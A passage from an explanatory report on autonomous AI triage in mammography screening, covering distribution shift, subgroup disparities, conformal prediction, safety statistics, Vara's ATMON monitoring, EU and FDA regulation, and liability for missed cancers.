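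Staff also need to learn what a referral means, and a short explanation is unlikely to be enough. Jabbour and colleagues' participants had to select the correct meaning of a deferral before they could continue, but they still missed more treatments. Tang and Chen cite work by Qazi and colleagues in which faulty AI output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after they had been trained to use AI. Practice on referred cases, with the correct diagnosis revealed after each one, would at least show clinicians how often disease is present when the AI withholds its answer. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training as a remedy but have not tested it.

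## Confident errors under changed conditions and in patient subgroups

Confident errors are the most dangerous kind in an autonomous tier because nobody checks the exams that the AI scores very low. When an exam with cancer gets a middling score, a radiologist may still find the cancer.

Confident errors become more likely under distribution shift, when the cases a system is used on differ from those it was tuned on. The threshold does not change, but a score below it no longer means the same thing.

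### A change in how common the disease is

Suppose a hospital takes software tuned on a screening population, where 0.6% of women have cancer, and uses it in a clinic for women at higher risk, where 3% do. If cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both places and only their proportions differ, the correct risk follows from the odds, p ÷ (1 − p):

new odds = stated odds × (odds of disease in the new group ÷ odds of disease in the old group)

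The odds of disease are 0.0060 at a prevalence of 0.6% and 0.0309 at 3%, about 5.1 times as high. A stated risk of 0.0005 therefore corresponds to a real risk of about 0.0026 at the higher prevalence. To keep clearing only exams with a real risk below 0.0005, the hospital would have to lower its stated-risk threshold to about 0.0001.

The share of cancers below the old threshold stays the same, so software that cleared 2 of 60 cancers among 10,000 screened women would clear about 10 of 300 in the clinic. A limit on the miss rate, such as one set by a conformal threshold calibrated only on diseased patients, would still hold, but a limit on the risk per cleared exam would not.

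*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found across 30 medical image tasks that a change in prevalence can degrade both the calibration of a score and the decision rule based on it. It proposes that the hospital estimate its own prevalence, recalibrate the scores to match, and then set the decision rule.

In practice, other things usually change along with prevalence. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to recognise chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in India, where 62.5% of the patients had it. On held-out patients from that hospital, all five ranked every patient with the disease above every patient without it. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7% of whom had the disease, their ranking was close to chance. Conformal prediction sets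 that should have contained the right answer for 90% of patients contained it for only 21% to 25% of the Boston patients.

One classifier apparently labeled every Boston patient as ill, since it gave them all the same answer and was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had the disease. Its calibration error of 0.76 suggests that it did so with near certainty. The test was unusually harsh because seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston data, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data.

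### New scanners, software and sites

Mammography machines process their images before anyone sees them, and the processing differs by manufacturer. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 past exams from a Swiss screening programme that used three kinds of machine. The AI scored each exam from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose a single threshold of 23 for all the machines, then a separate threshold for each, maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity each time.

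| Machine | Median score, all exams | Median score, cancers found at screening | Sensitivity at the common threshold | Sensitivity at the machine's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 65.7% | 77.1% |

With the common threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images. The lower scores remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. An executive of the AI's maker told the researchers that most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the gap.

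With 35 cancers, the true sensitivity on Philips images could be from 48% to 81%. A threshold for clearing exams would be well below 23, so the AI would miss fewer cancers in an autonomous tier than it did here. But a programme that set one clearing threshold for all three machines would take a larger risk with the women examined on the Philips machine.

Scores can also shift upward. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI silently alongside normal screening at 12 London sites. They had set its threshold on data from 2016, and by 2023 the images had changed. In the first weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked the exams as well as before.

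*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a larger shift in a UK regional programme. The vendor's threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration cut the recall rate to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it.

A programme would notice a jump in recalls within days. A fall in scores is much harder to spot, because the software clears more exams, radiologists have less to read, and the missed cancers take months or years to surface.

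*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of the two human readers with an AI on 275,900 mammograms. The results were no worse than with two human readers, within a set margin, for every manufacturer and site. However, a human still read every exam in that design and could catch what the AI missed.

Mammography machines often differ, even within one country. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found that software versions, processing settings and X-ray doses varied. It did not test how these differences affect an AI.

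### Diseases missing from the training data

A network can choose only among the answers it was trained to give. It separates them with boundaries, and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so an unfamiliar image far from the boundary gets a very confident answer. Suppose a feature in a tissue sample is twice as strong as in any training image, and this doubles the difference between the logits from 6 to 12. Confidence then rises from 99.75% to 99.9994%.

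In Olsson and colleagues' study of unusual prostate biopsies, how well referral prevented errors depended on the type of tissue. Without referral, their AI misclassified 16 of 36 biopsies with adenosis, a harmless crowding of small glands, and 5 of 6 containing Cowper's glands, normal glands that can resemble cancer. With conformal prediction, it referred all the adenosis biopsies but still confidently called two of the Cowper's gland biopsies cancer. Among 11 cancers of a type that resembles harmless shrinkage of the glands, it called one benign. Of these three remaining errors, only the missed cancer would reach a patient in a system that automates only benign results.

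With this protection, the AI didn't correctly clear any of the harmless lookalikes in the set, so a pathologist would have had to read almost all of them.

Conformal prediction can also fail to signal uncertainty about images that clearly differ from the training data. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, trained three networks on cervical smears from Kenya and tested them on images of bone marrow cells. The prediction sets should have grown to reflect the uncertainty, but they grew for only one network. When the researchers added noise to the smear images, the sets grew for a different network. Hagos and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks, not to the conformal methods. The same methods were much better at identifying smears that experts found ambiguous.

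### Misleading cues in the image

Sometimes a network learns to recognise something that accompanies a disease instead of the disease itself. For example, networks apparently took the measurement markers beside skin lesions as a sign of harmlessness. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give another example, from chest X-rays, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so many training images that show fluid also show a tube. A network that relies on the tube can miss fluid in a patient who doesn't have one. These patients need the diagnosis most, because their condition may still be undetected and untreated.

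A developer who knows about such a cue can test the system separately on patients with fluid and no tube. Average accuracy would hide the problem if most patients with fluid had already been treated.

### How withholding answers widens gaps between groups

Jones and colleagues tested what happens to groups like this when a model answers only if it is confident. In all five of their datasets, including the chest X-rays, a misleading cue made the model less accurate for some groups. Withholding uncertain answers raised average accuracy on every dataset, but accuracy for the worst-off group rose less or fell.

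They explain this with a number called the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate confidence as ½ × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen answer. A confidence of 0 means 50%, and a confidence of 1 means 88%. With a threshold of τ, the model withholds every answer with a margin between −τ and τ, so:

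accuracy on the answers kept = share with margin of at least τ ÷ (share with margin of at least τ + share with margin of −τ or less)

In this invented example, the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy if the model always answers | Accuracy on the answers kept | Share of answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
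| Easy for the model | 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Hard | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Mostly misread | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Accuracy rises in the first two groups, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. In the third group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so accuracy falls when the doubtful ones are removed. If that group made up a tenth of patients and the easy group the rest, overall accuracy would still rise from 80% to 91%, and a hospital that looked only at the average would miss the third group's decline.

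Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric curves of this general kind, a group's accuracy on the answers that are kept rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. Real margins follow these curves less closely, and on the chest X-rays the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In a language task, withholding half of all answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

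The disadvantaged group can be the patients who have the disease. When a disease is rare, a model may give most sick patients a risk below 50% and so classify them as healthy. If it then withholds its low-confidence answers, many of the sick patients who still get an answer are those it classified as healthy with high confidence.

This probably explains much of what Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner found in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. They tested models for detecting 25 conditions in intensive care patients. The best standard model, which combined health records with chest X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.739 when its predictions for all patients were counted, but an average of only 0.705 across the possible thresholds for withholding predictions.

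The model's calibration error looked small, at about 2 percentage points. When the researchers split the error by whether patients had the condition, it averaged 49 points for those who did and 9 for those who didn't. Withholding answers tended to work worst for the conditions with the largest errors among patients who had them. Temperature scaling made little difference. Giving rare conditions more weight in training improved the averages, but the gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant.

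The 49-point error overstates the miscalibration. If 5% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 5% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated, but the same calculation gives an error of 95 points for the patients who have it. The figure is still a useful warning that a model with a low average calibration error can be confident that many sick patients are healthy.

### Breast density, ethnicity and skin tone

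Dense breast tissue and tumours both appear white on a mammogram, so dense tissue can hide tumours. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 past British exams and found no notable difference in the AI's relative performance by breast density, age, ethnicity or deprivation.

Some of those groups were small. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the AI's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. The comparison also used a threshold for recalling women, not one for clearing exams. A clearing threshold that missed 3% of the study's 2,001 cancers would leave only 60 misses to divide among all the groups. Few other studies help, because none of those in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* planned in advance to report results by ethnicity.

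Data on skin lesions in black and brown skin are scarce, and a conformal guarantee can't make up for that because it holds only on average. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that the average could hide poor results for black patients. On a standard dataset of skin images covering seven conditions, they found that the prediction sets met the overall target but contained the right diagnosis more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

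Good data for a small group takes a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 3% of skin cancers in people with dark skin, a study would need 99 such cancers and no misses.

### How far the remedies work

Software can compare incoming images or scores with those from development and raise an alarm if they differ. In the Swiss programme, the median score of 3 on Philips images, against 8 and 10 elsewhere, would have been an obvious sign, visible without waiting for a cancer diagnosis. But an alarm doesn't measure how much harm the difference does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two common detectors on several prediction tasks using tabular data. Both reported a shift on every task, although the share of prediction sets containing the right answer ranged from 12% to 100% across tasks. A hospital that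 stopped its software at every alarm would often stop it needlessly.

Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in small patches of tissue images from three clinics, then applied them to images from two others. The conformal guarantee failed at the new clinics, and it also failed at the original ones when the researchers changed the proportion of tumour patches. Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

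One slide provides a great many patches, but screening finds few cancers. The Philips machines in the Swiss study yielded 35 cancers in two years, just above the 33 needed for a 3% limit on the miss rate. Collecting enough for a 1% limit would take well over five years, and a software upgrade might make the threshold obsolete before then.

Kelly and colleagues used a faster method. After about two weeks, they adjusted the threshold based mainly on how many women the AI flagged, which brought the rates down to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. This can correct scores that have all moved up or down together, but it doesn't help when the AI ranks cases less accurately. Even with a separate threshold for Philips images, the AI still missed 8 of 35 cancers on them. The adjustment could also do harm if the AI flagged more women because more of them had cancer, since the programme would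 then be cancelling a justified increase.

The same shortage of cases makes it hard to set separate thresholds for patient groups. In the Swiss programme, 2.6% of women had extremely dense breasts. If their cancer rate were 0.6%, a programme would need about 210,000 screening exams across all women to collect the 33 cancers needed for a 3% limit in that group. Where the data are too sparse, excluding the group from the autonomous tier by a written rule is safer. NICE has in effect done this by requiring human review for black and brown skin.

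A developer can also try to make the model perform equally well for every group during training. Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error in whichever group was doing worst. Withholding answers then improved accuracy in every group, with small gaps remaining on the chest X-rays and one other dataset. The method requires the developer to know the group of each patient in the training data, so it can't protect an unlabelled group.

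Researchers have also tried to adapt conformal prediction to shift, with partial success:

- Reweighting. The developer gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. This preserves the guarantee if the weights are exactly right and the link between image and diagnosis hasn't changed. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and *KMM-CP* (2026) explains that the guarantee then depends on how good the estimates are.
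- Calibrating without diagnoses. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, used the model's own answers in place of the missing diagnoses. This recovered some of the lost reliability on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, at the cost of larger prediction sets. In an autonomous tier, larger sets mean more referrals.
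- Continuous adjustment. Adaptive conformal inference changes the cut-off after each outcome, depending on whether the last set contained the right answer. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, it restored the target under severe shift but made the sets much less informative. It also needs prompt outcomes, and breast screening may not provide them for years.

Even a guarantee that holds may not protect patients in an autonomous tier. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies across all prediction sets, not separately to those with a single answer, which are the only ones the software acts on. A 90% guarantee is met even if 90% of patients get a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" and the other 10% get a single wrong answer, in which case the software would be wrong about every patient it handled alone. They recommend methods that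 directly limit the error rate among accepted answers.

A method can also meet an overall target while failing at one hospital. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested several methods on tissue images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. All of them, including ordinary conformal prediction, met the 90% target overall. With that mixture, a method could meet the target with 94.4% at the first hospital and only 50% at the second. The paper's own method was more evenly reliable across the images, with prediction sets of about the same size.

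## Safety evidence, monitoring, approval and liability

Because a statistical guarantee can fail at a new hospital, a programme also has to count the cancers its autonomous tier misses in clinical use. Misses are rare, so a low count is weak evidence of safety until it covers a great many exams.

### How many cleared exams a safety claim needs

Suppose a programme follows up n cleared exams and finds no missed cancer. The true risk per exam is probably still above zero. Its 95% upper limit is the value of p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no misses:

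(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show a risk below 1 in 3,000, a programme needs about 9,000 cleared exams with complete follow-up and no missed cancers. To show that the software clears fewer than 1% of cancers, the programme needs about 300 cancers, none of them cleared. At 6 cancers per 1,000 exams, that takes about 50,000 exams.

Planning a study around zero misses is unwise, because even a good system will usually have one or two. The table shows study sizes that would demonstrate the same limit of 1 in 3,000 while allowing some misses. The last column gives the chance that a system with a true risk of 1 in 5,800, the rate in PRAIM, would pass.

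| Misses allowed | Cleared exams needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 21% |
| 2 | 18,900 | 37% |
| 5 | 31,500 | 54% |
| 10 | 50,900 | 73% |

PRAIM was large enough to pass, with an upper limit of about 1 in 4,500 on its miss rate. AITIC had too many misses to pass, with 11 in 19,917 cleared exams. But neither count includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

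Counting interval cancers would put the target, a risk below 1 in 3,000, out of reach. In MASAI, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer after ordinary double reading. If software cleared the exams of a third of these women and 60% of all exams, there would be about 1 interval cancer per 1,000 cleared exams, which is too high for a study of any size to show that the target was met. Anyone making a safety claim therefore has to specify whether it covers every cancer in the autonomous tier or only those that a radiologist would have found.

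### Comparing the misses with ordinary care

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, count the risks and benefits separately. They applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer, to 114,229 past mammograms from one US centre. 864 of the women received a cancer diagnosis within a year of the exam. Radiologists had recalled 716 of them at screening and missed the other 148.

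Clearing an exam does extra harm only if a radiologist would have caught the cancer. On the other side, radiologists with fewer exams to read might find some cancers that they used to miss. Bernstein and colleagues combine the two effects:

extra missed cancers = cleared cancers that radiologists had caught − f × cancers that radiologists had missed among the exams they still read

Here f is the share of those earlier misses that radiologists would now find. The researchers compared two thresholds, using an f of 30% as an illustration.

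| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cleared cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed among the other exams | 129 | 66 |
| Extra missed cancers if f is 30% | None | 121 |
| Healthy women spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The higher threshold was chosen to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and the paper describes it as mathematically optimal. Because there were 113,365 healthy women and 864 with cancer, this method gives one missed cancer the same weight as 131 unnecessary readings, which few screening programmes would accept. Even if radiologists found all 66 cancers they had previously missed among the remaining exams, the programme would still miss 75 more cancers than before.

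With the lower threshold, the total number of missed cancers doesn't rise, so there is no need to assign a value to a missed cancer. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators could set thresholds this way, but nobody has measured f. A programme can clear about 21% of exams without missing more cancers overall if f is 10%, and about 53% if f is 70%. The rise in prevalence after triage is probably too small to improve radiologists' reading much, so f could be close to zero unless the AI also shows them what it found. Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring f in an experiment where radiologists read the same exams with and without triage.

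The total can also stay the same while different patients are diagnosed. At the lower threshold, 30 women would miss a diagnosis they would have received under ordinary care, and about 39 others would gain one.

The method is more useful than the numbers. Mirai cleared 36% of the exams, including 5.7% of the cancers, a much worse result than that of the software in the German study. Mirai was also given only ordinary mammograms, whereas the radiologists had tomosynthesis images for some women.

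### Finding misses after release

Once radiologists stop reading the cleared exams, a programme loses the feedback that let the PRAIM and AITIC researchers count missed cancers. A random audit restores some of it by having radiologists read a sample of the cleared exams without knowing which ones they are. Suppose a programme clears 60,000 exams a year and misses 10 cancers that radiologists would have found, and a software update raises that number to about 30. An audit of 5% of the cleared exams, or 3,000 a year, would include on average 0.5 of these cancers before the update and 1.5 after it. The audit would have more than a one in five chance of finding none in the year after the update. Finding one would be only weak evidence that the software had got worse, because the audit could easily have found one before the update too.

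The programme can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling mainly from exams that scored just below the threshold. If 10,000 such exams contained 80% of the missed cancers, reading 3,000 of them would reveal two or three cancers a year before the update and about seven after it. But this sample would miss confident errors, such as a type of tumour that the AI scores very low, so part of the audit sample should still come from the whole cleared group.

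Cancer registries provide a fuller count of missed cancers. The programme checks its list of cleared women against the registry for every cancer diagnosed before the next screening round. Experts then re-examine the old mammograms, mixed with normal ones so that they don't know which women had cancer, and judge whether the tumour was visible. The programme needs this review to distinguish a miss by the software from a tumour that grew after the exam. The count also needs to include cancers found at the next screening exam, since a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms in between. This process takes at least one full interval between rounds, so the results come too late to prevent much of the harm.

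Staged release limits how many women a hidden fault can affect. A cautious sequence would be:

1. The software runs silently while radiologists read every exam as usual.
2. One radiologist reads the exams that the software would clear, and two read the rest.
3. The software reports a small share of exams alone, with a large audit.
4. The programme raises the share and shrinks the audit as results come in.

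The first stage can supply the 300 cancers needed to test a 1% limit. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find that many in six months, but a single site that screens 10,000 a year would need five years. Sites therefore have to pool their results. Pooled results can hide a problem at one site.

Vara's approvals have followed a similar path. Its software first tagged exams for radiologists, as in PRAIM. In 2025, Vara obtained a European certificate for software that acts as an independent second reader, and a year later it obtained the certificate for reporting exams on its own.

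### ATMON, Vara's monitoring system

Vara attributes the 2026 certificate largely to ATMON, short for Autonomous-Triage Monitoring. According to Vara, ATMON does the following at each site:

- It sets and monitors the operating point, which determines how many exams the software clears.
- It tracks changes in mammography machines, the health of the computer system and daily performance signals.
- It watches the cancer detection rate and the recall rate.
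- If any of these moves outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

The company says this draws on seven years of tracking every case its software has handled.

Some of these signals respond quickly. A site with 10,000 exams a year handles about 200 a week. If the share the software clears jumps from 60% to 70%, the change will stand out from chance within a week or two. ATMON should therefore be good at catching a new scanner or faulty update that shifts most scores in the same direction.

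The cancer detection rate at a single site responds too slowly to a fault to protect patients. The same site finds about 60 cancers a year, and chance can move that number up or down by 15. If the software began clearing 10% of cancers instead of 3%, the site would find only about four fewer a year, too few to stand out from chance variation. A fault confined to one type of tumour or one group of women would be even harder to see. Monitoring like this complements an audit and a link to a cancer registry but cannot replace them.

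Vara compares its product to an aircraft's autopilot, with ATMON alerting radiologists when they need to take back control. The comparison is somewhat flattering, because a pilot who takes over can still save the flight, while returning a site to full reading protects only the women screened afterwards. A programme should also have radiologists read the exams the software cleared shortly before the alarm. This needs only staff time, since the images are still on file.

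This account of ATMON comes from Vara. The main outside assessment is by the notified body, an organisation authorised by an EU government to certify medical devices. The Next Web reports that Vara has not named it. Vara's announcement doesn't give the alarm limits, how often a site has crossed them or how many alarms were false. An independent group could test the system by feeding it old exams with a known fault, such as scores shifted by a new scanner, and measuring how many women the software cleared before the alarm.

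### What the European certificate permits

Vara's product has a Class IIb certificate under the EU Medical Device Regulation, the second highest of four risk classes and one below DERM's. The certificate covers organised screening programmes, so the software may not clear a woman who has come in with a lump. At least one radiologist must read every exam that the software doesn't clear.

CE certification allows Vara to sell its triage AI but doesn't oblige any screening programme to use it. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that use depends on national guidelines and on whether a clinic is ready. Vara acknowledges that some customers' guidelines don't yet permit its use, and doesn't expect any programme to switch immediately.

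Professional advice in Europe has so far assumed that a radiologist sees every exam. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, set out the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging. They treat every commercial AI tool as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may overrule, which requires the radiologist to open the exam. They accept that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers. For tomosynthesis, they consider the evidence insufficient to recommend AI, although radiologists may use it while reading.

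The recommendations also call for close monitoring of recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates wherever a programme introduces AI. That suits a tool that assists radiologists. But when AI clears some exams autonomously, all three rates come only from the exams that radiologists have read, so new guidelines would also have to require an audit or registry follow-up of the cleared exams. The recommendations date from August 2025, before the MASAI interval cancer results were published and Vara was certified, and may well change.

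The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices of this kind. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to monitor it, override its output and stop it. Vara's post presents this as a current requirement that ATMON helps to meet, but The Next Web points out that the EU has postponed the duty for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028.

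ATMON alone may not satisfy the duty when it applies. Vara describes the requirement as keeping a human "on the loop", or supervising the system as a whole instead of approving each result. ATMON lets people stop the software at a site, but an alarm about a site's average is not a reason to reverse one woman's result. A programme could strengthen its case by letting radiologists open any cleared exam and giving a woman or her doctor the right to request a human reading.

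### Rule-out devices in the United States

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads a screening mammogram, so no human would read the exams that an autonomous tier marked as normal. The imaging vendor RT Medical writes that the FDA has never cleared software to read mammograms autonomously. Existing triage software moves suspicious exams up the radiologist's list. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth researchers weigh safety of using AI as breast imaging triage tool* describes reporting normal exams without a radiologist as a possible future use.

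US law does not rule out autonomous diagnosis in principle. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test, through its De Novo route for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. But IDx-DR reached people who often had no eye tests. An autonomous mammogram reader would replace a radiologist, so its maker would have to show that removing the radiologist does no harm.

*ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* (Ridley) reports that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA in 2020 to wait before creating a route to approval for such products. Their objection explicitly covered software that identifies normal exams. According to RAPS (2020), the regulatory affairs society, they wanted developers to test such AI on varied patients and machines at several sites. They also wanted long-term checks after release and labels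 listing the equipment on which the AI had been validated. The Swiss results on Philips machines suggest that the request for labels was sensible.

FDA authorisation is not good evidence that a product improves patients' health. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 AI devices that the agency had cleared or approved by December 2025 and could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial. Three had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Many AI devices only help a clinician who makes the decision, so weak evidence may do limited harm. In an autonomous tier, no clinician makes the decision, so the standard of evidence needs to be higher.

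### Generative AI and the test of competency

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and changes no policy. Vara's product is not generative, but the paper's ideas would matter for systems like Decision2Care, and the same reasoning could be applied to other devices.

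Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper ranks risk along two axes. One is the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. The other is what the software does, with four levels:

- It gives information without recommending an action.
- It directs the user towards an action.
- It takes an action under a health professional's supervision.
- It acts fully autonomously.

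The ranking applies to each function of a device. This suits graded autonomy better than a single level for the whole product, because the function that clears exams could face stricter tests than the one that flags suspicious areas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination would require. The FDA's paper also doesn't relate the ranking to the agency's existing device classes.

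The more novel proposal is to assess generative AI somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, because nobody can test the unlimited variety of inputs a language model can receive. The developer would first run standard tests of the device's clinical knowledge, analytical ability, communication, performance across different populations and safety behaviour, which includes recognising a problem and passing it to a human. The developer would then confirm the results with real patients' data, perhaps by running the device silently in a clinic.

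Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the pass mark might be the performance of a median clinician or the consensus of a panel. For an autonomous tier, the regulator should compare the whole arrangement with ordinary care, not just the software's error rate with a clinician's. In the earlier example of 60 cancers, the AI misses two (3.3%), while a radiologist reading every exam would miss about eight (13%). But the radiologist also misses some of the cancers the AI passes on, so the programme misses between nine and ten in total. The discussion paper does raise the possibility of judging a clinician and a device together.

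Average competency also provides little information about how errors cluster. Regulators license doctors partly on the assumption that colleagues with different weaknesses will catch some of each doctor's mistakes, but every copy of the same software has the same weaknesses.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could work for a device whose mistakes soon become apparent, such as one that adjusts a drug dose and receives the next blood test result. It is poorly suited to a system that clears cancer screening exams, because monitoring takes years to reveal mistakes. Lenz writes that the agency has accepted this tradeoff in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to apply it in practice.

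A pilot called TEMPO already tries something similar. According to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*, it lets companies supply certain digital devices without prior FDA authorisation, as part of a government payment scheme for chronic care. The companies collect data on patients while the devices are in use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides mental health therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. Outside the pilot, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but none that used generative AI.

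Covington expects formal rules to take months or years. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's paper drew more than 500 responses, with conflicting advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis ranking but wants the FDA to refine it. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The FDA's paper does not settle that question.

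### Who answers for a missed cancer

When a radiologist misses a visible tumour, the patient can claim that the radiologist was negligent. If software cleared the exam without a radiologist's decision, a claim would have to target the screening programme, for how it chose and ran the system, or the manufacturer, for selling a defective product.

Hospitals and doctors' groups want manufacturers to carry most of the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups made this case to the FDA in October 2026, arguing that a tool's maker is best placed to evaluate it. Hospitals have also told the agency that manufacturers should do the monitoring. This position is partly self-interested, but it is reasonable for faults that only the manufacturer can detect, because a hospital cannot inspect the training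 data or compare its scores with those of every other site.

Doctors have particular reason to worry about being blamed for a machine's errors. In 2024 Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), said that a federal rule on discrimination by algorithms would make the clinician alone liable for the harm, Law360 reported. The AMA also insists that doctors keep control over AI. Its June 2026 policies, described in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), call for audits and physician oversight, and its chief executive has publicly raised concerns about the Utah prescribing pilot. The worry about liability and the demand for control are hard to reconcile in an autonomous tier, because a doctor who had to oversee 6,000 unread exams would be responsible for misses without a realistic chance of preventing them.

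"Locked" AI models, which don't change by themselves after release, still need monitoring once they are on the market. In London, a fixed screening threshold flagged far too many women because the images had changed, although nobody had altered the AI. This is evidence against the Medical Device Manufacturers Association's argument to the FDA that locked models may carry less risk and might not need such monitoring.

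Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, which in her experience doesn't always happen, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

A sensible way to extend this to individual misses is to hold whoever controlled the cause responsible. The table shows how contracts and policy could apply that principle to a screening programme, though courts may decide differently.

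| Cause of the miss | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The software misreads an ordinary exam that it was certified to assess | Manufacturer |
| The programme uses it on women with symptoms, outside the certificate | Programme |
| The programme installs a new scanner without telling the manufacturer | Programme |
| The monitoring system fails to react to a change that it should detect | Manufacturer |
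| The software refers the exam and the radiologist misses the cancer | Radiologist or employer |

The first row is the hardest to apply, because a miss doesn't prove that the product was defective. Suppose the manufacturer states a miss rate of 3%, the programme accepts it, and the software performs as described. The software will still miss some women's cancers, even though nobody has broken a rule. A regulator's approval doesn't settle these women's claims either. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how a standard based on the average clinician would fit with legal liability.

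A woman may also have to show that a radiologist would probably have found her tumour. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists had missed 19 of the 49 cancers cleared at the lower threshold. An expert who already knows where the tumour was will tend to find it obvious on her old mammogram, so a fair review would need readers who don't know the outcome.

Programmes could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand with the manufacturer on who pays for misses within the stated rate. They could compensate the women affected without requiring proof of fault, since they knowingly accept those misses to save radiologists' time. They should also tell women before screening that software alone may report their exam. A woman who believes that a doctor has read her mammogram may trust a normal result too much and wait longer before reporting a lump.
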